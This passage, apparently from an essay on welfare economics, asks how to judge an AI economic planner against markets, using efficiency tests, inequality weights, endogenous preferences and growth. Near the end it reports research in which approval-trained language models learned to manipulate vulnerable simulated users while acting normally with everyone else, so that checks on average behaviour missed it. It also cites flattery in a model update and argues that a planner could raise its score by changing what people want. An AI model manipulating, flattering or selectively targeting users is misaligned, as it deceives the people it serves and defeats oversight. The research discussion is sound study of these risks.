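This can't happen in the three-household example, because it has only one good, so the economy that produces more always ranks higher. It becomes possible when the two economies produce different mixes of goods, as a real planner and a real market surely would. Valuing everything at current prices doesn't solve the problem, because Ann and Ben's market economy produces more if bread costs more than cheese and less if cheese costs more. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and reversing it fails. But W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that even this stricter test can rank one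 arrangement above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

### The second welfare theorem

Kaldor wanted economists to judge efficiency and leave the distribution of income to politics. The second welfare theorem is the strongest argument for separating the two. According to the theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome, whatever its distribution of income, if the government first redistributes what people own.

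The second welfare theorem requires convexity, which for consumers means that they like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. For firms, it rules out economies of scale. Under these conditions, plus a technical one about continuity, every efficient outcome has a set of prices at which no household can afford anything it would like better than its share, and no firm can earn more by producing something else. The government gives each household just enough wealth to buy its share, and ordinary trading then produces the outcome.

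An AI planner therefore can't beat the ideal market combined with the best transfers, whatever weights the metric puts on different people, because that market can also reach the outcome with the highest weighted total. Wanting more for the poorest household is a reason to support redistribution but not, by itself, planning.

Real economies don't meet all the conditions for markets to be efficient, so a planner could sometimes do better. A railway is expensive to build, but carrying one more passenger costs very little, so it loses money if it charges only that cost. No single price both covers its costs and fills its seats efficiently. A planner could build it anyway, but so could a market economy if the government subsidised it.

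The harder problem is redistribution. The transfers mustn't depend on anything people choose to do, or people will change what they do. A government would like to tax people on what they are able to earn, but it can see only what they do earn, and if it taxes that, some of them will work less. Parson thinks Max might avoid this problem, under certain additional assumptions, by taking all taxes from inframarginal rents, which are the gains people make on a deal beyond what they needed to go ahead with it. If a buyer would have paid 50 for a book that costs 20, Max could take some of the remaining 30 and the sale would still happen. But Max would have to know that the buyer would pay 50, and a buyer who expected the tax would have a strong incentive to say 25.

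Money may also be unable to make up for some losses. Perrier adds rights to the theorem and finds that transfers alone aren't enough when no quantity of goods could replace what a right is worth to a person. For example, if someone would accept no payment for being told where to work, a planner that assigns them a job can't compensate them with money.

### Negishi's weights

A total can give some people more weight than others, and with one set of weights, no planner can outperform the ideal competitive market. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that an equilibrium of this market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more unit of income. An extra unit adds little to a rich person's utility, so rich people get large weights.

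When utility is the logarithm of consumption, an extra unit is worth 1 divided by consumption, so each household's weight is proportional to what it already consumes. In the example, 20, 40 and 120 become weights of 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9:

- Market: (1/9) ln 20 + (2/9) ln 40 + (6/9) ln 120 ≈ 4.34
- Planner: (1/9) ln 30 + (2/9) ln 45 + (6/9) ln 90 ≈ 4.22

With these weights, the market's division produces more total welfare than any other division of 180 or less, because the best way to divide any amount is in the ratio 1 to 2 to 6, which the market already uses. The weights came from the market's own distribution of income, so they can't provide independent evidence that the distribution is good.

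Negishi devised his method to prove that an equilibrium exists, and it is sound for that purpose. The problem is treating his weights as a moral standard, a practice Elizabeth Stanton criticised in climate economics in 2011. Modellers use Negishi weights in some models that divide the world into regions because the optimal policy would otherwise include large transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

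Ordinary cost-benefit analysis implicitly does something similar. A household's Negishi weight multiplied by its marginal utility is always 1, so a small gain in money counts the same whoever receives it. Adding up money therefore weights utilities in favour of people who have more.

### Inequality aversion

The sum of money and the unweighted sum of logarithms are two cases of a single formula, which Anthony Atkinson made standard in 1970. It adds up

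c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

for every household, where c is its consumption and η (the Greek letter eta) is inequality aversion. When η is exactly 1, the formula is replaced by the logarithm of c. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), so η determines how fast its value falls as a household gets richer. At zero, a unit counts the same for everyone. At 1, it is worth six times as much to the household on 20 as to the household on 120.

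The raw totals are hard to compare across different values of η. Atkinson suggested a more readable number, the level of consumption that would produce the same total if every household had it.

| Inequality aversion (η) | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| 0.54 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| 1.3 | 42.3 | 48.0 |
| 1.4 | 41.2 | 47.6 |

As the value rises past about 0.54, the option with the higher total welfare changes from the market to the planner. At 0.54, an extra thousand is worth about 2.6 times as much to the poorest household as to the richest, so anyone who thinks the ratio should be higher ought to choose the planner on this measure.

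Inequality lowers total welfare in this formula only because extra consumption does more good for people who have less. Someone who objects to the gap between rich and poor in itself would want a different formula.

### What governments use

Some governments have put a figure on η. The UK government tells analysts to calculate a group's weight as

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

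with all incomes adjusted for household size. It describes 1.3 as an estimate based on a review of international evidence. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted result next to the weighted one.

If the middle household's 40 is the national median, the poorest household gets a weight of 2.46, the middle one 1, and the richest 0.24. Switching from the market to the planner then produces a weighted gain of 24.6 for the poorest household and 5 for the middle one, and a weighted loss of 7.2 for the richest. The total is a weighted gain of 22.4, compared with an unweighted loss of 15.

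The size of that gain depends partly on the weights, which fix the value of an extra pound at each household's starting income. This approximation is reasonable for a small change such as a new bus lane, but here the poorest household's consumption rises by half, and the last pound it receives does less good than the first. If we start from the planner's figures and switch to the market, the same formula gives a weighted loss of only about 9.8. The planner still does better, but the full sum is more accurate for changes this large.

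British guidance isn't consistent about η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0, while citing published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* discusses the choice of figure again. Richard Layard and his colleagues arrived at 1.3 by examining how income relates to reported happiness in surveys from many countries. Other researchers infer η from income tax by assuming that the government meant everyone to give up the same amount of utility. Their estimates therefore reflect what politicians have thought fair as much as how money affects people.

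The United States went further in November 2023, when OMB revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, to let agencies weight costs and benefits with an exponent of 1.4. It later reversed the change. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), defends such weights, arguing that they make a dollar's worth of impact represent the same welfare whoever receives it.

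One critic, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023), worried that two sets of results could confuse the public, and that officials would believe they were making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". The warning is fair, but leaving the weights out is also a value judgment, and one that is easier to overlook.

A more practical objection is to the decisions the weights would produce. With an exponent of 1.4, a flood barrier that saves $100,000 of property for people on $20,000 a year would rank above one that saves $1.2 million for people on $120,000. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that applying the weights to property could cause substantial inefficiency. It also argues that in safety rules, the weights would give rich people less protection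 against the same danger. Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of dying, but the evidence suggests that this amount rises more slowly with income than the weights fall. If the two changed at the same rate, a given reduction in risk would count the same for everyone.

These objections apply even more strongly to an AI planner, because it would use the weights for everything. With η at 1.3, the planner in the example could leave the richest household with only 58 and still beat the market. Total consumption would then be 133 instead of 180, a fall of about a quarter. A defender of the unweighted total would say that taxes and benefits can help the poorest household with a smaller loss of consumption, so the planner should maximise money and leave redistribution to the tax system. This is a good argument if the tax system does redistribute, but otherwise the poorest household stays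 on 20.

OMB withdrew the new circular in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies are asked to describe who gains and who loses, but they don't weight those gains and losses in the total. Britain still uses an η of 1.3. All the official values of η are well above 0.54, so any of them would favour the planner in the example, while an unweighted American analysis would favour the market. The American change followed a change of president, without any new evidence that an extra dollar matters less to the poor than previously thought.

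### Harsanyi's reply

Any value of η above zero requires the comparisons between people that Robbins thought unscientific. The economist John Harsanyi defended them in two papers in the 1950s. He argued that a rational person choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in them, would choose the one with the higher average utility because it offers better prospects. If the two societies have the same population, the one with the higher average utility also has the higher total.

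For the three-household example, this means choosing between two lotteries. The market gives equal chances of 20, 40 and 120, and the planner gives equal chances of 30, 45 and 90. Someone who doesn't mind risk would choose the market, which pays 60 on average against the planner's 55. A more cautious person might choose the planner, because the worst result is 30 instead of 20. Here η measures caution, and the figures in the inequality table are the certain incomes someone would accept in place of each lottery.

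Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need the imaginary lottery over lives. Suppose that each person's preferences about risky prospects, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The result is striking because the assumptions look mild and none of them involves adding utilities.

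The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Treating people equally still requires putting their utilities on a common scale, which Robbins had objected to. Harsanyi replied that people compare each other's welfare all the time, as a parent does when deciding which of two children needs more help, and that they can do it well or badly. If two people behave alike in every observable way, he saw no reason to assume a hidden difference in how they feel. On this view, the Brahmin needs evidence for his claim that he is ten times as capable of happiness.

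This is persuasive for people, who have similar bodies and brains, but it would help much less with the AI systems in Perrier's models, which could behave like people for quite different reasons. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles, so they measure how people feel about risk. A timid person and a bold one might benefit equally from a pay rise and still choose different gambles. The theorem gives a reason to add up these utilities, but we need a further argument to show that they measure welfare.

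### Beyond consumption

In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow applied the lottery over lives to real countries. They imagined living a life picked at random from a country's population, with its consumption, working hours, inequality and chances of dying at each age. Then they asked what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. If the share is 80%, the country's welfare is 80% of the American level. They used the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to an η of 1.

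France shows how much welfare can differ from income. In 2005, its income per person was 67% of the American level, and its consumption per person was about 60%. But French people lived about three years longer than Americans, worked around 535 hours per person a year compared with 877, and had more equal consumption. With these differences included, French welfare was 92% of the American level.

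Other countries did worse than their incomes suggest. Russia's income was 37% of the American level and Mexico's was 29%, but Mexico had slightly higher welfare, at 22% to Russia's 21%, largely because Russians died much younger. Welfare and income are still closely correlated across countries, so income is a decent rough guide to welfare. It is less reliable for comparing places with similar incomes, and a competent planner and a well-run market might well produce similar incomes.

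The welfare figures depend on the value assigned to a year of life. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million. A lower value would shrink France's gain from its longer lives. The designer of an AI planner would also have to choose such a value, since it determines how much consumption the planner should give up to extend people's lives.

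## Measuring satisfaction when the economy shapes what people want

Jones and Klenow had to put a value on a year of life before they could compare France with the United States. Judging an economy by preference satisfaction, or how far people get what they want, appears to avoid such decisions. If one household wants a piano and its neighbour wants a fishing boat, nobody has to decide whether music is better than fishing. Someone who distrusts planners may find this criterion easier to accept than most, because it doesn't depend on the planner's own opinions.

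Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson formalized this method in 1938. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes the first, she reveals that she prefers it. Her choices are consistent if she never takes the second basket when she could have had the first. Welfare economics usually adds the assumption that what she prefers is good for her. The term "revealed preference" often covers both the assumption that choices show preferences and the assumption that satisfying those preferences is good for people. If both held, a planner could measure satisfaction from sales records.

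### What choices fail to reveal

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, points out that he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, believes that aspirin relieves it, and believes that the white object in his hand is aspirin. If a dishonest chemist sells him chalk instead, his purchase doesn't show that he likes chalk.

Choices also depend on what happens if people do nothing. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose from under half of new employees to 86%, although they could join or stay out under both systems. An observer relying on revealed preference would have to conclude that most new employees didn't want a pension before the change but did after it.

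How much people value a product can also depend on who else uses it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students in 2023 how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if their friends stayed on it. But the same students would have paid $28 on average for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many of them mainly wanted to avoid being the only one missing out, so their daily use didn't show that TikTok made them better off.

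In all these cases people still have a preference, and a well-informed observer could look for it in other ways. An AI planner might be rather good at this. A different problem arises when the economy has helped to create the preference.

### Goods and free time

Preferences are endogenous when the economic system they are used to evaluate has helped to form them. Bowles distinguishes this from an ordinary response to incentives. A commuter who drives less because petrol has become expensive may still want to drive as much as before. Her preferences have changed only if she would still drive less after the price came back down.

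Milton Friedman defended taking wants as fixed by arguing that explaining them is the psychologist's job. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel reply that economists can't compare the welfare that different economic systems produce without knowing how preferences form. Leaving that question to psychologists makes sense for predicting next month's price of wheat, since tastes for bread won't change much by then, but it makes less sense for comparing two economies in which people would grow up wanting different things.

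Suppose the market gives a person 10 units of goods and 4 of free time, and the planner gives her 6 and 8. If she grows up under the market, she puts a weight of 0.7 on goods and 0.3 on time, and if she grows up under the planner, the weights are reversed. Her satisfaction is the weighted sum, so under the market, with the preferences she forms there, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

| Preferences used | Market | Planner |
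|---|---|---|
| Formed under the market | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Formed under the planner | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Each system outperforms the other when judged by the preferences it produces. Weighting the two sets of preferences equally gives a tie, but there is no obvious reason to treat equal weights as the neutral choice.

The scale is arbitrary, so 8.2 against 7.4 doesn't show that the market satisfies its people better than the planner satisfies its own. Multiplying both planner-formed weights by 1.2 would raise the 7.4 to 8.9 without changing any choice she makes. Robbins raised the same problem about comparing Ann with Ben, but here the comparison is between two versions of the same woman.

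The three-household example has the same weakness. Harsanyi's lottery favours the planner only if people are cautious enough, with inequality aversion above about 0.54. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models an economy in which people's attitudes to risk depend on their exposure to market risks. People would choose the market if living in one made them bolder and lowered the figure to 0.4, but they would choose the planner if a safer life under it raised the figure to 1.

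The reversal depends on how far preferences move. In the goods-and-time example, with a weight of w on goods, the market scores 4 + 6w and the planner 8 − 2w, so the planner wins only when w is below 0.5. A planner that lowered the weight from 0.7 to 0.55 would have changed people considerably but would still score lower than the market under both the old preferences and the new ones (6.9 to 7.3 under the new). So it matters whether real economies change preferences, and by how much.

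### Galbraith's dependence effect

The best-known attack on taking wants at face value comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1998, first published in 1958). He argued that as a society gets richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them, which he called the dependence effect. This can happen passively, as when a neighbour's new car makes a family want one. Producers also create wants through advertising, on which American firms spent about $110 billion in 1987.

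Galbraith thought a rich economy can't justify making more goods by pointing to wants that its own production created. He compared it to a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, anyone who found him a silk shirt would be doing him a favour. But if he bred them himself, and every shirt he bought stirred them to greater effort, he might ask whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons. For the same reason, welfare might be no greater at a higher level of production than at a lower one.

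Hayek answered Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from the society around them, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Galbraith's reasoning, he said, would imply that literature is worthless, because nobody wanted novels before anyone wrote them and schools deliberately teach children to like literature.

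Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't determine its value, but a version of Galbraith's point still holds. A smoker who lights a cigarette relieves a craving he wouldn't have if he had never smoked, and he may end up no better off than someone who never started. A reader of Jane Austen gets more from the book than relief from wanting it. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare having the want and satisfying it with never having had it. We can't make that comparison from people's choices, because people choose with the wants they already have.

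Hayek's other argument was that no producer can decide what consumers will want. Each one tries, but so do its rivals, and people are also influenced by their friends. The evidence Bowles cites partly supports Hayek. In studies of why people switched brands of food or soap, or picked a film, personal contact mattered considerably more than advertising. But Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He dismissed the possibility because there were many producers, but a planner might not have any rivals.

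### How an economy could change preferences

Bowles collected the evidence on how economic institutions affect preferences and sorted it into five channels:

- Framing. Someone who pays tax for a service may regard it as a citizen's right, while someone who buys the same service compares its price with other things she could have bought.
- Motivation. Pay and other outside rewards can change whether people do something because they want to.
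- Norms. The way an economy organises exchange affects how often the same people meet again, and so whether a reputation for honesty is worth having.
- Tasks. People carry habits from work into the rest of their lives.
- Upbringing. Parents and schools teach what children will need in order to make a living.

He admitted that little of the evidence would persuade a determined sceptic. Some of the best evidence concerns work. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their children and their leisure. Because independent men could also be more likely to find independent jobs, Kohn's team followed people over time, and found that jobs affected values and values affected jobs. In Sweden, Robert Karasek studied workers from 1968 to 1974, when many jobs were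 redesigned. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the result was statistically significant in eight of the nine groups he checked.

An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer bears directly on Pigovian Max's taxes and subsidies. Subjects in groups of five each decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Some groups played eight rounds of the ordinary game, in which a selfish player contributes nothing. Others played eight rounds of a modified game, in which random assignment of the payoffs made it profitable to contribute everything. All the groups then played seven rounds of the ordinary game. Among the groups that could talk before each round, those who had played the modified game contributed less than the others, and their answers to a questionnaire suggested that fairness guided them less. Frohlich and Oppenheimer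 thought that people who had profited from doing the right thing had no practice in doing it at their own expense.

A planner's pollution tax might similarly stop people from polluting while it is in force but leave them caring less about pollution once it ends. The evidence is one laboratory result, and the players' habits may have faded within the week. But the result concerns the kind of policy that Max would apply to a whole economy.

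Bowles also built a small model of how tastes spread. Suppose a share p of people have a taste for long hours, and the rest prefer free time. Children copy whichever taste seems to pay better, but they also copy whichever is more common. The mix of tastes stops changing when

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = b_time − b_hours

The right-hand side is how much better off people are if they prefer free time. On the left, α is the weight of conformity in what children learn, σ is the strength of the pull towards the common taste, and k is the share at which conformity favours neither taste. A taste can be widespread without being good for the people who have it. For example, with α at one half, σ at 2 and k at one half, three-quarters of the population can go on preferring long hours although this leaves them worse off by 0.5.

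### East and West Germany

The division of Germany came close to an experiment on whether an economic system shapes what people want. In 1945 the Allies drew a border for reasons unrelated to what Germans wanted from the state. Average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war. The East then spent 45 years under communism, and in 1990 it adopted the West's institutions.

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a household survey from 1997 and 2002, with about 11,400 responses from former West Germans and 7,000 from former East Germans. The survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, raising a family or in need of care. Respondents could choose anything from "only the state" to "only private forces". In 1997, easterners were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than westerners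 of similar age, job, education and household income to want the state to take all or most of the responsibility.

Easterners had more to gain from state support, since the East was poorer and had about twice the unemployment. But accounting for how likely each household was to receive government transfers left the difference in attitudes almost unchanged. The difference was also larger among older people, as one would expect if communism had caused it. Among people born after 1975, who had known communism only as children, easterners were 3 to 11 points more likely to favour the state. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the difference was 21 to 49 points. In the West, older people tended to want less from the state than younger people did.

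Migration is the most serious problem for this comparison. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if this explained the whole difference, the easterners who stayed would have kept their views after 1990. But the difference shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points in five years, and about two-thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds. So migration cannot be the only cause, but it could still explain part of the difference. A later study, *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, leaves out everyone who moved between East and West Germany and estimates a difference of similar size for 1997.

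Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected that East and West Germans would think alike 20 to 40 years after reunification if the difference kept shrinking at the same rate. But in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) report that convergence had slowed considerably, and that easterners still wanted more redistribution than westerners 27 years after reunification. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with an eastern parent were more likely to think the state should be responsible for supporting families and the elderly.

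The effect is therefore real and long-lasting, but smaller than the reversal in the goods-and-time example. Forty-five years of an exceptionally intrusive state changed the answers of roughly one person in six. The survey questions were about the role of the state rather than goods and leisure, so the results give no estimate of how far an economy can change the weights people place on those two.

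### Do markets make people fairer or more selfish?

German reunification allowed a comparison of two whole political systems, which differed in their schools and newspapers as well as their shops. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tried to get closer to the effect of markets themselves. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports their experiments in fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the main experiment, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish proposer who expects a selfish partner should offer almost nothing.

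Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher in societies that traded more in markets and in those where making a living required more cooperation beyond the family. Together, these two factors explained 68% of the variation between societies. An individual's own wealth or involvement in trade explained little, which suggests that people were following the norms of their group.

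Critics of capitalism might have expected the opposite result. But fifteen societies are a small sample, and those that trade more may differ in other ways that affect how people treat strangers. The game may also have meant different things in different places. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates obligations.

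Armin Falk and Nora Szech reached a gloomier result in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered German students €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. The mouse was surplus and due to be killed, but it would live out its natural life if the student refused. When students decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market where a seller who held the mouse bargained with a buyer over €20, 72% of sellers agreed to let it die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

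However, the students deciding alone chose only once, while the traders had ten rounds. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later tested trading and repetition separately and found that only repetition caused the erosion. People who face the same moral choice repeatedly become more willing to take the money, even without a market. A planner that asked people to make such choices repeatedly might have the same effect.

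These experiments measure behaviour while the market is operating, so they don't establish whether markets make people better or worse. By Bowles's definition, a preference has changed only if the behaviour continues elsewhere. The German evidence is stronger on this point because the easterners' attitudes outlasted the system that had encouraged them.

### Which preferences should count

If a planner would change what people want, the metric has to specify which preferences to use. The simplest option is to use the preferences people have before the change. A population raised under the market would then score the market 8.2 and the planner 6.6, so it would reject the planner. This rule prevents a planner from justifying itself by changing people's minds, but it favours whichever system came first. A population raised under the planner would score the planner 7.4 and the market 5.8, and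 would reject the market. The rule also gives people no way out of a system under which they have learned to expect little. Amartya Sen has long pointed out that people in lasting poverty may adjust their desires to what seems possible. Over fifty years, most of the people whose preferences the rule protects will also die, and their grandchildren will never have held those preferences.

Judging a change by the preferences people have afterward has the opposite defect. Almost any change can pass this test if people get used to it, so a planner could pass by persuasion alone. The move from market to planner and the later move back both pass, much as both moves passed the Kaldor–Hicks test in Scitovsky's example.

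A more cautious rule accepts a change only if both sets of preferences favour it. Neither system passes in the example. If the planner still offered 8 units of free time, it would have to raise its output of goods from 6 to about 8.3 before people with market-formed preferences also chose it. A very capable planner might reach that target. But the rule rewards a system for producing extreme preferences, because thorough indoctrination would make any system nearly impossible to replace. If the market had led people to put a weight of 0.95 on goods, the planner would need about 9.8 units, almost as much as the market provides.

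Philosophers have often preferred to ask what people would want if they were well informed. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. This test works better for restaurants than for economies, because the economy people live in first can affect how they judge the second. Mill's test seems to favour the opinion of East Germans in 1997, who knew both systems, over that of West Germans, most of whom knew only one. But the East Germans had grown up under communism and then experienced the market during a period of high unemployment. More facts wouldn't remove the effect of that order, and an AI that chose which facts to show people could influence their judgments further.

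Another possibility is to look at people's preferences about their own preferences, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of free will in 1971. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. A woman raised under the market might weight goods at 0.7 and wish she cared about them less. If she would like her weight to be 0.4, the planner outscores the market, 7.2 to 6.4. It seems reasonable to discount cravings that people themselves reject. But Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority merely by being about another desire. An economy can also shape these higher-level wishes, and one that taught people to love shopping could teach them to be proud of loving it.

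Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion, which he set out in 2004 and developed in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), judges an economy by what people can choose, whatever they turn out to want. It therefore doesn't require finding the right preferences. Someone who changes her mind has just used her opportunities differently. By this standard, an economy that let people choose between 10 units of goods with 4 units of free time and 6 units of goods with 8 units of free time would be better than an economy that offered only one of the two.

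Sugden's rule is probably the most attractive one for a defender of markets, but it doesn't automatically favour them. Many employers offer only jobs with fixed hours, so a market can leave out the option of a job with more free time. A planner that made shorter hours widely available would add to people's opportunities, while one that imposed them on everybody would take some away. When each economy offers something the other doesn't, deciding which set of options is better requires a view about how much the different options matter, a judgement Sugden hoped to avoid. His rule also counts an option as valuable even if people take it only because a skilful advertiser has talked them into it.

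None of these rules is neutral. Requiring both sets of preferences to agree seems the safest when the change is large and hard to undo, provided nobody has deliberately produced either set. However, this rule often leaves the question undecided.

### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan raised a more basic objection in *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence*, a short note from 1982. He argued that people find out what they will choose when they face a real choice, rather than starting with a complete ranking of options that the market helps them to satisfy. An economist can describe them as having maximised something only afterwards. On this view, even an all-knowing designer couldn't reproduce the market's outcome, because no such outcome exists until people have traded. The objection applies to all the rules for choosing among preferences, since they assume that people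 have a set of preferences at any given moment and that a planner with enough information could work out what a market would have produced from them.

Hayek's argument concerns knowledge that people already have, such as a shopkeeper's, which a planner might collect with better sensors. Buchanan goes further and argues that shoppers don't yet know what they will choose. The Cosmos Institute similarly argues that taking part in exchange changes people.

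The objection seems too strong if taken literally. Bakers can predict fairly accurately how many loaves they will sell on Tuesday, and they couldn't if customers' choices didn't exist in any form until the shop opened. The objection is more convincing for choices people have rarely or never made, such as whether to change careers or move abroad. A planner's forecast of these choices might just be a guess about something the person hasn't decided.

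The objection also creates a problem for defenders of markets. If people have no preferences apart from their choices, nobody can claim that markets satisfy preferences better than planners do. Buchanan could accept this, since he valued markets for letting people exchange voluntarily. That is a reason to value the process whatever results a planner achieves. This argument has less force against Pigovian Max, because people still choose for themselves, although at prices Max has altered.

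### Changing wants instead of meeting them

A planner that aims to satisfy preferences can raise its score by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want what they have. In the goods-and-time example, people who come from the market rate the planner's economy 6.6. The planner could raise this to 7.4 by producing about 1.1 more units of goods, almost a fifth more. It could also reach 7.4 with no extra production by persuading people to put a weight of 0.3 on goods and 0.7 on time. If persuasion takes fewer resources than building factories, a planner that maximises the score will choose persuasion, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone.

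Markets have this incentive too, and in the example it is stronger. Moving 0.1 of the weight from time to goods adds 0.6 to the market's score, while moving it the other way adds only 0.2 to the planner's. But no single firm collects the market's gain, and Hayek pointed out that rival firms try to shape people's wants in different ways. A planner would get the full benefit and could coordinate its messages, its prices and the school curriculum. Hayek described a producer that would prove Galbraith partly right, and a planner is much closer to it than any firm of his day was.

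Parson lists how to define the social welfare that Max would pursue as one of the unsolved problems of his proposal. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined a general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). AI designers often represent what a person wants with a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. Most methods treat this function as fixed, but in Carroll and colleagues' model, each action the AI takes can affect both the world and the person's reward function. The designer then has to specify which version of the person judges which outcome.

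Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this, several of which correspond to the rules already described. They found that all eight either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious, and they suggested that there may be no straightforward solution. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever people want at each moment has a reason to make them easier to satisfy. If it goes by their original preferences, it may resist changes that they would welcome, such as learning to enjoy music. Another approach uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI's influence. An economic planner using this approach would again have to choose a baseline, since without the planner people would have developed their preferences under some kind of market. The strictest approach allows only actions that every version of the person would approve, and an AI that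 follows it may do very little.

Later that year, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate these users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation. Something milder happened with real users in 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that April because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

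The incentive matters because recent evidence suggests that AI is good at persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading people to donate is very different from changing what they want out of life, and communism took decades to change German attitudes by the amount that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured. But a planner would also have decades, and it could talk to everybody.

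In an earlier experiment, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One possible safeguard is therefore to have independent auditors check a planner's statements for accuracy, which would be much easier than deciding which preferences are authentic. The auditors could also stop the planner from scoring itself on preferences it had campaigned to change. Neither measure would remove the planner's influence altogether, because a planner that gave people 8 units of free time for twenty years would change how much they valued free time without telling them anything.

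## Measuring growth and innovation

Twenty years is also long enough for a small difference in growth to add up. Economists distinguish static efficiency, getting the most out of today's resources and methods, from dynamic efficiency, raising what the economy can produce later. The two can conflict. A factory produces the most this month by running every machine, but its engineers have to take some machines out of use to test a new process.

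Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that an economy that always makes the best use of its current possibilities may do worse in the long run than one that never does. He thought large firms with some monopoly power drove much of economic progress, because their profits paid for research and rewarded success. If he was right, a planner that removes monopoly profits might run today's factories better but have worse ones in thirty years. Parson accepts that some of the profits Max would target serve this purpose, since patent and copyright law deliberately give inventors market power.

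The evidence from power plants and food banks concerns only static efficiency. The electricity auctions made better use of existing plants, and the food banks' bidding reallocated food that donors had already given. Neither result shows which system would lead people to invent better power plants.

### The three households after forty years

In the three-household example, consumption grows 2.0% a year under the market and 1.8% under the planner. Suppose every household's consumption grows at its economy's rate, and measure welfare by the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of 1. The planner starts ahead by

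[(ln 30 + ln 45 + ln 90) − (ln 20 + ln 40 + ln 120)] / 3 ≈ 0.0785

per household. This is worth about as much as an 8% rise in everyone's consumption.

Because welfare is measured in logarithms, steady growth adds the same amount of it each year: ln 1.020, or 0.01980, under the market and ln 1.018, or 0.01784, under the planner. The planner's lead shrinks by 0.00196 a year and disappears after 0.0785 / 0.00196, or about 40 years. After that, average welfare is higher under the market, and the gap keeps widening.

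The market takes longer to overtake the planner in cumulative welfare, until about year 80, because it first has to make up for what households missed in the early decades. The average also hides a large difference between households. The poorest one consumes more under the planner for about 207 years.

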